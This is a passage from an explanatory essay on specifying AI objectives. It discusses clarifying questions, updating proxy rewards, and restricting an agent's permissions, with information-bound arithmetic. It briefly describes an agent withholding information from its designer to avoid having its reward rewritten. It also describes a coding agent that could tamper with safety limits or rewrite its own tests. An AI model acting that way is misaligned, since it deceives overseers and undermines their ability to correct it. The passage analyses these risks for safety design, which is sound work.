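Young's examples raise a real difficulty. If a doctor can treat either one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate ones, people may disagree about which choice does less harm. A longer message cannot settle the disagreement if there is no agreed answer to describe. Someone first has to decide whose judgment counts or how to combine several judgments, and the bit-counting arguments apply only after that decision.

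### Asking, updating and limiting the agent

Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could keep learning what people want while operating. In the case with a million groups of outcomes, the designer needed 4 million bits because the message had to cover every group. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks about it, the attainability factor disappears, and 4 bits are enough for the same level of safety.

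Someone still has to answer the agent's questions, though. If one attainable outcome in a thousand is safe, a person has to examine a thousand on average to find a safe one, and each may be a plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. So asking greatly reduces the information the designer has to send, but not necessarily the work of judging outcomes. The simulated users in tests of clarifying questions never had to do that work.

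The designer can also replace the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this helps. If the agent may destroy any amount of an unmentioned feature for a negligible gain, the designer should switch it off immediately. If the agent wastes nothing, so that a feature falls only when another one benefits, the designer should name the features whose increase adds the most utility for the resources it takes. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and quality. When all four features reach 5, they are equally worth increasing, and the designer should stop the agent there, at the maximum utility of 20.

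This works only if the agent moves slowly enough for the designer to react between updates. The designer must also see how all the features are doing, including community well-being, which was left out because it is so hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the agent keep every unmentioned feature exactly as it is, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the agent would then have to avoid changing things that nobody has listed for it.

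Updating a reward function resembles the planned renegotiation of a contract, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out a danger specific to reward functions. An agent that predicts the designer will rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the current one. The designer would then be basing updates on reports from a system that has a reason to mislead.

Limiting what the agent can do reduces the other factor in the bound, the number of bits needed per fallback outcome. Suppose the electricity company removes the coding agent's access to the safety limits and the simulator. An agent with an unrelated goal can then do less damage, so q rises, say from 0.001 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, that number falls from 4 to 0.03, and at an attainability of one in a million, the total falls from half a megabyte to 3.7 kilobytes. If q reaches the threshold, the bound falls to zero regardless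 of attainability.

Removing access can also put some good outcomes out of reach, which lowers attainability and raises the bound again. The company therefore has to choose which permissions to remove. Simulator access is an easy choice, because the agent doesn't need to rewrite its own tests to maintain the grid's software.
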